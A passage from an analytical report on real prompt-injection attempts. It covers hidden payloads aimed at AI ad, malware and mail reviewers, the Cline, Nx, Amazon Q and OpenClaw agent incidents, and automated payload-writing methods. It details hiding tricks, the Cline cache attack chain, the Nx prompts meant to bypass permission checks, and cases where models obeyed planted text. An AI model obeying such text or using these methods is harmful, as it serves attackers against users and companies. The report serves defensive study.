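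| GitHub | Nakibly and Babo | Private projects and payloads in plain view |
| Email | Microsoft | Instructions in the message itself or in an attachment |
| Tools for agents | Ox Security | Tools that companies build for their own use |
| Calendar invitations, internal files and stored memory | None of these studies | Everything |

The doctored invoice sent to Marlow would not appear in any of these datasets. Microsoft searched email traffic, but only for links that open an assistant, and the invoice contains no such link. Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or disallow crawling, which excludes most social media. Google has seen injections there but left them for a separate study.

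A search for known phrases catches attackers who write "ignore previous instructions", who are probably unsophisticated, but misses those who simply state that a supplier has changed banks, the style of attack that OpenAI finds most effective. Google's finding of low sophistication is therefore partly a result of its search method. The search for hidden text on GitHub avoids this problem, but it would have missed the README in the Friendly Fire demonstration, which gave its harmful advice in plain view.

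The scans can overcount attackers by including jokes and experiments, while missing the most careful attacks. A low count on the public web is much more reassuring for an agent that reads only public pages than for one that reads a company's incoming mail.

### Between a planted page and an agent's action

A scan shows only that a payload was on a page. For the attack to work, an agent must also open the page, follow the planted instructions, and have a tool that can do what the attacker wants and is not blocked from doing it.

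Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models follow planted instructions. They took 100 payloads from their collection and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them, with each page in four formats. The models followed the payload in 81 of 5,200 runs (about 1.6 per cent). The rate was 3.9 per cent when the page was reduced to plain text and 1.1 per cent when it kept its markup, which can reveal that a passage was hidden. Closed commercial models followed the payload in five of 800 runs. In six cases across all the models, a model identified the payload as malicious but still followed it.

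Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 attacks against five models acting as the targeted agents. One small, fast model carried out 19 per cent of them. When the researchers removed the hidden comments first, no attack succeeded. A project can also remove such comments without affecting its human readers, who never see them, but this would delete any notes in them that its own agents rely on.

Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, and ran it with 26 models on the page with the false licence fee. Four models paid, including Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the DeBank test, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake site when it was given other sources but not the official site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was given no other sources. No model accepted it when the official site was also available. Zscaler does not report a run without the hidden text, so these two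 errors may have come from the convincing imitation or the absence of the official site, rather than from the hidden text.

The payloads came from live sites, but the payments took place in an isolated test with no real money and no spending limit. No deployed system is known to have paid. Zscaler describes these results as "measurable real-world impact", but by the usual standard they are a demonstration that uses an observed payload.

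The closest thing to evidence of an effect is the public transaction record of the operator's Ethereum wallet. The wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the page requested, and Zscaler suspects that they came from earlier scams. Without an agent's log, even a payment of the requested amount would not show that an agent had sent it, because the page also asked human developers for the fee.

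## Attempts to make AI reviewers approve harmful content

Some attackers want only a favourable judgement from an AI system. A fraudster who gets an advertisement past an AI reviewer can take money from the people who see it, and so doesn't need the system to make a payment or send out a file.

### The advertisement for military glasses

In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a scam page selling "military glasses", with a fake special discount and made-up customer comments. Clicking the discount brought up a "Buy Now" button that led to a different site. The page also contained hidden text meant for an AI system that checks advertisements. The text said that a compliance team had already validated the content and that new system instructions replaced the old ones, and it repeated the word "approved" several times.

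The page's 24 injection attempts differed mainly in how the author had hidden or worded them. Some copies of the message had zero size, were transparent or lay far outside the visible page. Others were encoded or placed in parts of the code that ordinary software ignores. A script decoded one version only after a delay, so a scanner that checked the page as soon as it loaded would miss it. Some versions gave the command in several languages, including French, Chinese, Russian and Hebrew. Another imitated the end of a data record and added a new entry with the verdict already filled in.

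The author probably didn't know how the ad checker extracted text. One checker might process the raw code and another a picture of the page, so hiding 24 versions of the request for approval made it likely that at least one would reach the model. The versions weren't 24 separate chances of success, though, because a checker that processed the raw code would receive most of them together, and two dozen hidden requests are easier to notice than one.

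Unit 42 describes the page as the first reported case, to its knowledge, of a malicious injection aimed at an AI ad reviewer. It calls the case a "bypass" in a heading, but knows of no confirmed success against a deployed ad checker. It doesn't name an advertising platform that received the page or report testing the hidden text on a model. *Notes from Underground*, by the email security vendor Proofpoint, cites the page as a real-world example and adds that most reporting on prompt injection still comes from research and speculation.

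### Malware with messages for AI analysts

Security analysts increasingly use language models to examine suspicious programs. The model receives the code, explains what it does and may judge whether it is malicious. An attacker who writes such a program can put text in it for the model to process.

In early June 2025, somebody in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a piece of malware to VirusTotal, a public service that checks files with many antivirus engines. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) reports that the malware's creator apparently called it Skynet. Text in the program told an AI system to forget its instructions, behave like a calculator and reply that it had detected no malware. Check Point Research, part of a company that sells security products, gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1. Neither followed the planted instructions, and both continued their analysis.

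The report describes a single test of each model, so it can't establish a success rate, and newer models have since replaced both. Skynet also seems unfinished. It collected files such as a private login key but only printed them on the screen instead of sending them to an attacker. Check Point Research thinks Skynet may be an isolated component or an experiment, and can only guess why its author added the message.

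In November 2025, Koi Security reported a malicious package on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code, that imitated a popular tool for checking code for mistakes. When a developer installed it, it sent the attacker the machine's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys. The attacker had also put a sentence in the code that the program never used, telling the reader to forget everything and claiming that the code was legitimate and had passed internal testing. Koi Security, which sells protection against malicious packages, doesn't know whether the sentence fooled any security tool, and reports no test on a model.

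The package had nearly 17,000 downloads according to Koi Security, and 18,988 according to The Hacker News (2025). A simpler explanation for these figures than the sentence having worked is that the attacker could avoid a warning by changing the version number, and so had little need to persuade an AI reviewer. A public database of software vulnerabilities had listed the package as malicious since 20 February 2024 (OSV, *MAL-2024-1019*, 2024), but npm had not removed it. The original warning covered one older version, and the databases did not flag the versions that the attacker published later.

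SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a more elaborate message in a program that steals data from Macs and gives an attacker remote control of them. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security software company SentinelOne, attributes the program with high confidence to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea. The message consists of 38 fake system notices about failures such as expired tokens, a full disk and a lack of memory. The markers around the notices imitate those that an analysis tool might use to separate its own instructions from a suspicious file.

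According to SentinelLABS, these notices are meant to make the model stop early, shorten its analysis or refuse to continue. They contain no request for approval, so the benefit to the attacker depends on what the company does with an unfinished analysis. If the file goes to a human analyst, the attacker gains some time, but if the system closes the case, the refusal has the same effect as an approval.

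SentinelLABS does not report testing the notices on a model. It says that VirusTotal's static engines, which inspect files without running them, had not detected the program. The lack of detection isn't evidence that the notices worked, because these engines mostly match known patterns and don't follow instructions written in English.

### Phishing email with text for AI filters

A phishing email has to get past a filter before it can deceive a person, and many filters now use AI. An August 2025 email warned recipients that their Gmail password was about to expire and linked to a fake login page. Its plain-text version, which most mail programs don't display when a formatted version is available, contained text resembling instructions for a language model to produce extremely long chains of reasoning and at least ten different perspectives.

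The prompt in the email contained no request for a verdict, so the sender may have wanted to delay the analysis or distract the model from the malicious link. *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2025) quotes the researcher who found the email as saying that the text could instead be meaningless filler or a false flag. The email reached an inbox, but Cyber Security News' *New Gmail Phishing Attack Uses AI Prompt Injection to Evade Detection* attributes this to the legitimate bulk-mail service that sent it. Neither article mentions a test of the prompt on a model.

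An email of 6 September 2025 posed as an invoice from Booking.com. It contained hidden instructions for a language model to classify the message as benign, along with a ready-made assessment that described it as an ordinary, low-risk invoice from a business partner. The attachment exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in 2022. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* is based on a report by StrongestLayer, which sells email security, and doesn't state whether the hidden text changed any filter's verdict.

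Sublime Security, another seller of email protection, found a different approach more often in 2026. Sublime's Bertiger and Wescott describe scam emails padded with hidden, harmless text. One fake cloud-storage notice contained the small print of an Adidas newsletter. A health-insurance scam contained a passage from a romance novel in almost the same colour as the background. Sublime's product flagged both. Wescott told IT Brew, a technology news site, that he had seen a few dozen unique cases in one week, but added, "We did not see it work".

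Bertiger and Wescott call this indirect prompt injection, although the padding contains no instructions. The padding is meant to make the whole message resemble legitimate mail, so it could mislead even a model that never followed outside instructions. Commands such as "ignore previous instructions" made up less than 1 per cent of what Bertiger and Wescott saw, but they don't say whether this is a share of injections, phishing emails or all messages.

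Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, describe a Sublime case that they consider closer to the textbook form. The email contained a false invitation to review a document, then a long blank space, then small grey text that imitated data from Microsoft's Edge browser. Part of this text was in the first person, as if an AI assistant were describing its own work, and it ended with a statement that the assistant ignores embedded instructions. Scholten and Filar think the sender wanted a scanner to treat these sentences as its own reasoning.

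That interpretation is plausible but uncertain, because the text doesn't ask for a verdict. The sender may have used an AI assistant to write the email and accidentally pasted in some of its background text. Scholten and Filar themselves suggest that the false browser data could have another purpose, such as identifying the phishing kit. Sublime's AI analyst classified the email as malicious.

| Case | Target | Intended result | Test or detection | Known effect |
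|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military glasses, 2025 | AI ad checker | Approval | No model test reported | No confirmed success |
| Skynet, 2025 | AI malware analyst | "No malware" | Tested on o3 and GPT-4.1 | Failed on both |
| npm package, 2025 | AI code scanner | Acceptance as legitimate code | Flagged by Koi's product | Unknown for other tools |
| macOS.Gaslight, 2026 | AI malware analyst | Abandoned or refused analysis | No model test reported | Unknown |
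| Gmail warning, 2025 | Probably an AI mail filter | Probably delay or distraction | No model test reported | Unknown |
| Booking.com invoice, 2025 | AI mail filter | "Benign" | No model test reported | Unknown |
| Hidden padding, 2026 | AI mail filter | Classification as ordinary mail | Flagged by Sublime's product | No success seen by Sublime |
| False browser data, 2026 | Probably an AI mail filter | Unclear | Flagged by Sublime's product | Unknown for other filters |

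All eight cases are observed attempts, although the intention is doubtful in some, and none has a confirmed effect. The detections by Koi's and Sublime's own products are also weaker evidence than an independent test, because a vendor has little reason to publish an email that its product let through.

### Job applicants and academic authors

People who aren't criminals use the same method. A job applicant can hide an instruction in a CV for an AI reviewer to rate the candidate as extremely qualified, and an academic author can hide a request for a positive review in a manuscript. Unit 42 cites earlier reports of both practices. It describes the real-world cases before the advertisement as mostly low-impact or anecdotal.

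Unlike scammers, applicants and authors submit the document under their own names, so an employer or journal that finds the hidden text knows whom to reject. But applicants may think that everyone else is doing it, or that no person will ever open the file.

Little is known about how well hidden text works in live screening. It often changed the scores of CVs and papers in the laboratory tests described earlier, but those tests used older models. Even when an applicant gets an interview, only screening the CV again without the hidden text could show whether it made the difference. A human reviewer who uses a chatbot to assess a paper may also change the chatbot's recommendation before submitting it, so manipulating the chatbot doesn't always change the decision.

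### Why attackers target reviewers

One approval can expose many people to harmful content. An ad platform that accepts a scam ad may show it to thousands of users, who all see an ad that has already passed a check. A malicious package can likewise reach every developer who installs it. An attacker targeting an agent like Marlow's, by comparison, has to find a company whose agent can make payments and then work out how to trigger a payment.

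The attacker also often supplies everything the reviewer sees. An advertiser controls the whole page, including its code, and can fill it with as many versions of a message as the military-glasses page contained. The attacker doesn't need to know which tools the system has, since the approval they want is one of the reviewer's normal outputs.

Attackers usually lose little when an attempt fails. An advertiser whose page is rejected can change it and submit it again, perhaps from another account. The attacker also learns from each approval or rejection whether the latest version worked. Few attackers who target an agent inside another company get such clear feedback.

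In September, Microsoft (2026) described a phishing campaign in which it counted 148 finance-themed sender domains on a single day. The attackers made the domain names by recombining a small set of words such as "capital", "boost" and "funding". Blocking one domain may have hindered them little, because they could send the same message from another.

### Other checks, and the payload as evidence

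A company can limit the harm by combining the AI reviewer with other checks. Hidden text might cause a model to classify an email as an ordinary invoice, but it doesn't change the age of the sender's domain or the destination of a link. Wescott likewise told IT Brew that detection by language models should be one layer among several.

The same phishing campaign offers some evidence for this. From February to May 2026, the attackers sent huge numbers of emails containing invisible characters from a little-used part of Unicode, the standard that assigns codes to letters and symbols. Researchers had already publicised these characters as a way to hide instructions for AI systems. Microsoft found the emails with a search designed to detect prompt injection, but the ones it sampled contained no hidden instructions. The attackers had only placed an invisible character inside words such as "funding"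 so that filters wouldn't recognise the words.

Microsoft, which sells the email protection it was assessing, says that other layers, including checks on the sender, the links and the domain's reputation, flagged over 99 per cent of the messages without having to detect the characters directly. The result is encouraging, but at a million messages a day those layers could still miss almost 10,000. The trick was also aimed at word matching, so the result doesn't measure how well the other layers would compensate for an AI reviewer that had accepted a false claim.

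How much the other checks compensate depends on how a company combines the verdicts. Suppose 10,000 phishing emails are sent to Marlow, hidden text makes the AI filter pass 20 per cent of them, and the other checks independently miss 1 per cent. If an email must pass both the AI filter and the other checks, about 20 get through. If the AI filter can overrule the other checks, about 2,000 do. Companies that use AI to dismiss false alarms come close to the second arrangement, because the AI reviewer decides which warnings a person never sees.

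The payload can also reveal the attack, because an honest advertiser has no reason to hide two dozen requests for approval on a page. The sentence in the npm package seems to have led to the package's detection. The vulnerability databases had missed the latest version, but Koi Security noticed it because its product searches for code written to influence AI tools. Scholten and Filar list the hidden text among the main signals in their case, and Microsoft considers the invisible characters a strong warning because normal email rarely contains them.

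Even a strong signal can produce false positives. Microsoft's first search also flagged emails containing the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which use the same characters. Hidden padding is more ambiguous, since legitimate newsletters also hide text, for instance to control the inbox preview. As with the web scans, less obvious payloads may go unnoticed.

Microsoft recommends removing invisible characters from an email before any filter or AI assistant processes it, and treating their presence as a warning sign. A company could do the same with other hidden text, which would keep the attacker's words from the AI reviewer but preserve the evidence. This wouldn't have removed the sentence in the npm package, because it was visible in the source code that a scanner has to examine.

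## Incidents in which attackers used a victim's own agents

An agent with tools can do damage itself, whereas a deceived AI reviewer causes harm only if somebody relies on its verdict. Several real incidents since 2025 involved agents with tools, but some of these were ordinary thefts that happened to take place in an AI product.

The two kinds of attack differ in whether they would have worked if the agent had ignored the planted text. The attack on Marlow's invoice agent would have failed, because an agent that ignored the false note would have paid the right account. A theft with a stolen password would still have worked. One piece of malware can do several kinds of harm, and the answer may differ for each. The test covers only what an attack depends on, so someone still has to show that the agent followed the text.

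### Cline: from an issue title to an unauthorised release

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers run in their code editor or from the command line. Its maintainers work on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an issue to report a problem. On 21 December 2025 they added another agent, based on Claude Opus 4.5, to read and respond to new issues. According to *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the company's own report, any GitHub user could trigger this agent, and it could run shell commands, which means almost any program, on the temporary machine that GitHub provided.

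The security researcher Adnan Khan found that a stranger could use this agent to take over Cline's releases (*Clinejection*, 2026). The attacker opens an issue whose title looks like an error message and tells the agent to install a helper package before continuing. Installing the package automatically runs the attacker's script, so the agent can't inspect the script first.

The script then puts more than 10 gigabytes of junk in the project's cache, a store of files that GitHub's automated jobs share to save time. GitHub deletes the older entries to make room, and the attacker replaces them with altered ones. At about 2 a.m. UTC, the job that publishes Cline's nightly test version loads the altered files and runs the attacker's code. That job holds the tokens for publishing the test version, and those tokens can also publish the regular version.

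The issue agent had few permissions and could read the project's code but not change it. The danger came from the cache it shared with a more powerful job. The maintainers may not have noticed this connection because GitHub gives every job access to the cache, even jobs that don't use it.

Khan reproduced the opening step in his own copy of the repository. Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made. The same model had resisted 99.5 per cent of attack attempts in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe. The difference may be partly because the Cline maintainers' software copied the issue title into the prompt, so the model received a stranger's words as part of the maintainers' instructions, without a tag marking them as outside material. The request was also ordinary, since coding agents often install missing tools.

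Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried to reach the company several more times. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) gives the common account, that an unknown attacker exploited the flaw eight days after Khan published.

The attack had probably begun earlier. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), the researcher Michael Bargury recovers a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. An account called glthub-actions, with an L in place of the first "i", had opened the issue in Cline's real repository on 28 January, 12 days before Khan published. The issue's title closely followed Khan's test payload, which anyone could read because his copy of the repository was public. Five minutes after opening the issue, the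 account closed it and changed its title to "user error".

From 31 January to 3 February, Cline's nightly jobs failed in a way that Khan recognised, because his published tool for altering caches leaves the same trace when it malfunctions. On 10 February an anonymous correspondent told him that they had working tokens for Cline. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had replaced them all, but it had deleted the wrong npm token and left the stolen one active.

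On 17 February somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. Its only addition was an instruction to install OpenClaw, another open-source agent. The release was available for about eight hours.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Who did it | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2 January | Planted titles in a copy of the repository | Khan | Demonstration |
| 28 January | Planted title in the real repository | glthub-actions | Observed attempt |
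| 31 January to 3 February | Signs of an altered cache in nightly jobs | Unknown | Probable effect |
| 17 February | Release with the stolen token | Unknown | Release and token theft confirmed by Cline |

Nobody has published a log of the agent installing the package on 28 January. Rizwan presents the issue agent as the way in, but he describes what an attacker could do with it, not what it did that day. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that the exact method of the token theft has not been publicly confirmed, and Khan calls the issue agent only the most obvious path. Still, the copied title and the failures a few days later make another explanation unlikely. The Cline incident is therefore very close to a confirmed effect, and Cline's own logs might show whether the agent installed the package.

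Assuming the attacker got in through the issue, the attack depended on the agent's decision. If Claude had ignored the title, the attacker's script would not have run and could not have altered the cache. The attack depended just as much on ordinary security faults. Cline has since stopped using caches in jobs that handle publishing tokens, which would have blocked the theft even with the agent in place. Deleting the right token on 9 February would have prevented the release.

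It is doubtful that a criminal took part. Bargury believes the person behind the glthub-actions account was a bug hunter, someone who looks for flaws in the hope of a reward. The day before the attack on Cline, the same account attacked a test repository that Bargury says the software company New Relic kept to invite such attempts. The Cline release also installed a legitimate program rather than malware. However, nobody has shown that the same person made the release, and using a stolen token to put software on strangers' computers goes far beyond reporting a flaw.

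The number of victims is known only roughly. StepSecurity, a security company, counted about 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*, but automated build systems may account for some of them. Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. Cline's editor extensions were unaffected.

Rizwan calls the payload benign, while the vulnerability database entry *MAL-2026-1380* (OSV, 2026) lists the release as malicious code. OpenClaw isn't malware, and Cline reports that the attacker stole no user data. But OpenClaw can have wide access to a computer, and these users hadn't agreed to install it.

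### Nx: malware that gave orders to local AI tools

The attacker who compromised Nx, a widely used tool for building software, also got in through a title, but no model was involved at that stage. In August 2025 the attacker opened a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, with shell commands in its title. A script that checked titles passed the text to the shell, which ran the commands. Strumpflohner explains in *S1ngularity* how the attacker used this access to run a fake version of the project's publishing job and steal its npm token. Developers can fix this kind of flaw completely, as they can with SQL injection.

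On 26 August the attacker used the token to publish altered Nx packages, which stayed online for about four hours. When a developer installed one, a script in it copied passwords, GitHub tokens and npm tokens from the developer's machine. The script also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the tool with settings meant to switch off permission requests and prompted it to list files that might contain secrets. The script then uploaded what it had collected to a public repository in the victim's GitHub account.

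Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* counts more than 1,700 users whose secrets leaked in this way. Wiz, which sells cloud security, collected data on more than a thousand of these cases. Attackers later used stolen GitHub tokens to make public more than 6,700 private repositories from at least 480 accounts. Almost 90 per cent of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub removed the original repositories.

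The AI tools contributed little to the theft of secrets. About half the victims had at least one installed. Claude rejected almost a quarter of the requests, and a default limit on which folders Gemini could search caused almost a quarter of its runs to fail. Many other searches covered only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files. The malware uploaded about 20,000 files from 225 users in Wiz's sample, but they contained fewer than 100 valid secrets. More than 2,000 verified secrets leaked in the attack's first phase, so the AI search contributed at most about one in twenty of them.

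If every agent had ignored the prompt, the attacker would still have stolen the tokens and exposed the private repositories. The attacker relied on a model only to find the extra files. The attacker's program was already running on the machine and addressed the agent as its owner would, so the prompt was not an indirect injection. An ordinary program could also have searched for the files. Wiz suggests that attackers might prefer a model because it is flexible and may avoid detection, although it can fail in more ways.

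The attacker evidently noticed the failures and reworded the prompt several times in just over two hours. In *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, McCarty (2025) of the software security company Safety identifies four versions and reports running each on a Mac.

| Version and time (UTC) | Wording | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from 22:31 | Search for cryptocurrency wallets and keys | Refused every time | Complied every time |
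| 2, from 23:54 | "Authorised" penetration test | Listed 181,071 files | Listed none at first, then about 408,000 |
| 3, from 00:17 | General search for configuration files | Listed files in 2 of 10 runs | Failed every time |
| 4, from 00:37 | The same search, without source code | Listed 89 files | Mostly failed |

McCarty describes the files on the long lists as containing "potential credentials", but the second prompt covered almost any text file, including licences and introductory notes. A list of 181,071 such files could be less useful to a thief than a list of 89. The results for Claude also conflict with Wiz's finding that the words "penetration testing" led models to refuse. McCarty reports only one run of that version of the prompt with Claude, on one machine, whereas Wiz had data from many victims. The models' behaviour may have changed in the weeks between the attack and McCarty's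 article.

Refusals gave the victims little protection. A developer whose copy of Claude refused the first prompt still lost their GitHub token, because the malware had stolen it without using a model.

### Amazon Q: a prompt that no model received

A month before the Nx attack, somebody put a destructive prompt into the public source code of the Visual Studio Code extension for Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025) reports that a person who claimed responsibility told 404 Media they had submitted a pull request on 13 July 2025 and received administrator credentials "on a silver platter". Amazon released the altered code on 17 July in version 1.84.0.

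A hacker planted code meant to start Amazon Q's command-line agent and tell it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reports that the hacker wanted to expose Amazon's "security theater" and claimed to have had enough access to do much more damage. 404 Media judged the risk of deletion to be low.

AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the break-in to an access token with broader rights than it needed. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, found that the code had reached users but had failed because of a syntax error and changed nothing in customers' systems. AWS had first said that the code affected no end users, according to iTnews' *Code syntax error prevented hacked AWS AI dev extension from running*.

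The planted code started when a user opened the extension, but according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of software flaws, the error kept it from successfully calling the Q agent. The planned attack depended on a model's decision, since an agent that ignored the prompt would have deleted nothing. Because the attack failed before the model was involved, the failure doesn't show whether the model would have refused.

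No victims are known. Developers had installed the extension more than 964,000 times since its launch. Much of the coverage cites this figure, but it is the total for all versions, not the number of people who received 1.84.0. AWS withdrew that version and told users to replace it because the planted text was still on their machines.

The hacker could have added ordinary commands to the extension to delete files. Those would have worked without an agent and been more reliable than a prompt, but a prompt better demonstrated the weakness that the hacker wanted to expose.

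### Add-ons for OpenClaw

OpenClaw, the agent in the Cline release, can run programs and handle files on its owner's computer. Users extend it with skills, mostly from ClawHub, a public marketplace. Criminals began publishing malicious skills there early in 2026. Koi Security checked 2,857 skills and found that 341, or about 12 per cent, were malicious, according to Briefly's *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users*. Unit 42 notes that the security company Bitdefender found about 17 per cent of the skills it analysed to be malicious.

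Of the 341 skills, 335 tried to trick users into installing another program first by falsely listing it as a requirement. On a Mac, that program stole passwords and other data. VirusTotal (2026) describes one skill that sent Windows users to a password-protected archive containing a program that several antivirus engines detect as malicious. The skill's own file contained only written directions, so a scanner looking for harmful code would find none. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that other skills did contain harmful code. Both kinds of attack could succeed without changing a model's decisions.

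Trend Micro tested a skill that comes closer to an attack on the agent. Its instructions listed a command-line program as a prerequisite and linked to a website. OpenClaw visited the site, read the installation instructions there and could carry them out without the user. With Claude Opus 4.5 as its model, the agent recognised the trick and stopped. With GPT-4o, an older model from OpenAI, it either installed the program silently or kept asking the user to install a "driver".

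When the installation is silent, the attack depends entirely on the model following the directions. If the agent asks first, the person makes the final decision, though the agent's repeated requests may make the program seem trustworthy. The skill was a real one written by a criminal, but the installation that Trend Micro describes took place in a test. Trend Micro doesn't report how many users had agents that installed the program on their own, so the case is an observed attempt with a demonstration of how it could work.

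Koi Security's figure of 341 therefore can't be used as a count of attacks on agents' decisions. It also counts skills rather than victims, regardless of how many people installed each skill. OpenClaw's developers have since arranged for VirusTotal to scan every new skill, including for unsafe instructions, and the marketplace blocks any skill the scan flags as malicious.

### Thefts that did not depend on the model

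Lists of attacks on agents often include the package postmark-mcp, an MCP server. According to Help Net Security, its author published 15 harmless versions to build trust, then added a line of code that sent data out. Because the attack was in the tool's code and not in text planted for the agent to read, an agent could have used the tool exactly as its owner wished and still have leaked the data.

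The compromise of LiteLLM in March 2026 fails the test for a similar reason. Malicious code in the package stole credentials from the machines that ran it, whether or not a model was in use. Help Net Security blames the bot hackerbot-claw, but Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility and made money from the stolen credentials through ransomware and extortion gangs.

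The theft of access tokens for Drift, Salesloft's chatbot, belongs here too. A stolen token gives access to the same accounts regardless of what the chatbot's model would have decided.

More recently, the OECD's *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks* summarises a Google report on criminals who automate break-ins with their own agents rather than their victims'.

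| Case | If the agent had ignored the text | Harm known to have followed |
|---|---|---|
| Cline, 2026 | No theft by the suspected route | Unauthorised software, about 4,000 downloads |
| Nx, 2025 | Token theft unchanged, fewer files lost | Secrets of more than 1,700 users leaked |
| Amazon Q, 2025 | No deletion | None |
| OpenClaw skill tested by Trend Micro, 2026 | No silent installation | None counted |
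| postmark-mcp, LiteLLM and Drift | No difference | Theft of data or credentials |

The excluded cases can still matter more to a company than the others. LiteLLM may have exposed the keys to many companies' AI systems, and Google warns that an intruder with such access could use a company's own models to search for sensitive information. But the excluded cases need different remedies. Even if Marlow trained its invoice agent to resist every planted instruction, it could still lose its data to a tool like postmark-mcp. To prevent that, Marlow would have to check new versions of its tools before installing them and limit where the tools can send data.

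### Why coding agents dominate the record

Three of the four cases that involve text written for a model come from software development. OpenClaw is a partial exception, because people also use it for everyday tasks, and the malicious skills included supposed tools for summarising videos and tracking cryptocurrency.

The simplest explanation is that companies use coding agents more than other kinds. Of the 53 agent projects OWASP tracks, 28 are coding agents, including the five fastest-growing, according to Help Net Security. The investment firm a16z found that coding leads other business uses of AI by nearly a factor of ten.

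Help Net Security also cites published security advisories, but these are weaker evidence. The five projects with the most advisories have 118 in total. The workflow tool n8n has 57 of these, while the two coding agents, Claude Code and Roo-Code, have only 33 combined. Advisories also record reported flaws, so projects that many researchers examine tend to have more of them.

Coding agents also have powers that are unusually useful to an attacker. They often run shell commands, and they work on systems that hold passwords and publishing tokens. An attacker who misled Marlow's invoice agent might get one payment, but a single stolen token gave the attackers of Cline and Nx a way onto thousands of computers. Open-source projects also invite messages from strangers. Cline's attacker needed only a free account to submit an issue, and the agent responded to it without anyone at Cline having to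 open it.

Much of the technique was already available. The security company Aikido had publicly described the mistake in Cline's set-up, and Khan's tool automated the attack on the cache. Wiz places Nx in a series of attacks on GitHub's automated jobs that began without AI. An agent that ran commands for strangers gave anyone who already knew how to exploit such jobs another way in. The person behind glthub-actions went from a conventional injection against New Relic to a prompt injection against Cline in a day.

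Software development is also overrepresented in the record because so much of the evidence is public. Bargury could recover the deleted issue from an archive, and McCarty could use the package registry to date each version of the Nx prompt to the second. The data stolen in the Nx attack was in public repositories, where Wiz could count it. If somebody changed Harrow's bank details through Marlow's agent, the evidence would be in Marlow's mailbox and payment log, and Marlow would have little reason to publish either.

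## Attackers that use AI to attack AI

A person could have written the issue title aimed at Cline's agent in a minute without AI, but some security companies report a new kind of attacker. In *hackerbot-claw*, Sharma (2026) announces an era in which AI agents attack other AI agents. Sharma works for StepSecurity, which sells protection for GitHub's automated jobs.

An attack counts as using AI to attack AI only if the attacker uses AI and the attack targets an AI system's decision. Reports often establish only one of these conditions. The table gives a case for each combination.

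| | Aimed at an AI system's decision | Aimed at something else |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker reported to use AI | hackerbot-claw's messages to AI reviewers, 2026 | GTG-1002, 2025, and hackerbot-claw's attacks on automated jobs, 2026 |
| No reported use of AI by the attacker | Cline, 2026 | A flaw in the Chrome browser, 2026 |

The attackers in the espionage campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used AI but did not target an AI's judgement. The Chrome case is an ordinary software flaw in how the browser handled font settings. Datadog Security Labs' *TeamPCP hitting supply chains, AI agents leveling up* reports that attackers exploited it before Google released a fix in February 2026. The lower row is provisional because attackers seldom publish their methods and the person who targeted Cline may have had help from a model.

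### How a program learns to write payloads

Most of what is known about machine-written payloads comes from research. Suppose researchers want to trick a copy of Marlow's invoice agent into changing Harrow's bank details. They describe the agent's task and the change they want to an attacker model, which is a language model that writes the payload. Software plants the payload in a test email and runs the agent. It scores the attempt 1 if the bank details changed and 0 if they did not, and the attacker model then tries again.

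In a search, the attacker model receives the results of its earlier attempts and revises the wording until it has a payload that works for one task. In reinforcement learning, software adjusts the attacker model so that it becomes more likely to produce text like its successful attempts. The adjusted model can write payloads for tasks it was not trained on.

Both methods need only the target's behaviour. *Gradient-based* methods use the target's internal calculations to choose which token to change next, so the attacker must be able to inspect the model's internals. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* adapts one method of each type to agents, but the gradient-based one could run only on open-weight models.

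A score of 1 or 0 gives the attacker model little to learn from when almost every attempt fails. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, explain why this affects injections more than jailbreaks. A jailbreak gets measurably closer to success as the target becomes more likely to begin its answer with agreement. An injection has to cause an exact tool call, with the right account number in it. Their program, AutoInject, therefore has a second model compare each new payload with the best one so far. The reward for a payload is

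R = α·r_sec + β·r_util + γ·r_pref

Here r_sec records whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, and r_util records whether it also completed the user's task. The last term, r_pref, is the second model's estimate of the probability that the new payload is better than the previous best. The weights α, β and γ set how much each term counts. The attacker model can learn from two failures through r_pref if one came closer to working. It also learns from r_util to leave the user's work undisturbed, which would give an employee less reason to look for a problem.

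### OpenAI's automated attackers

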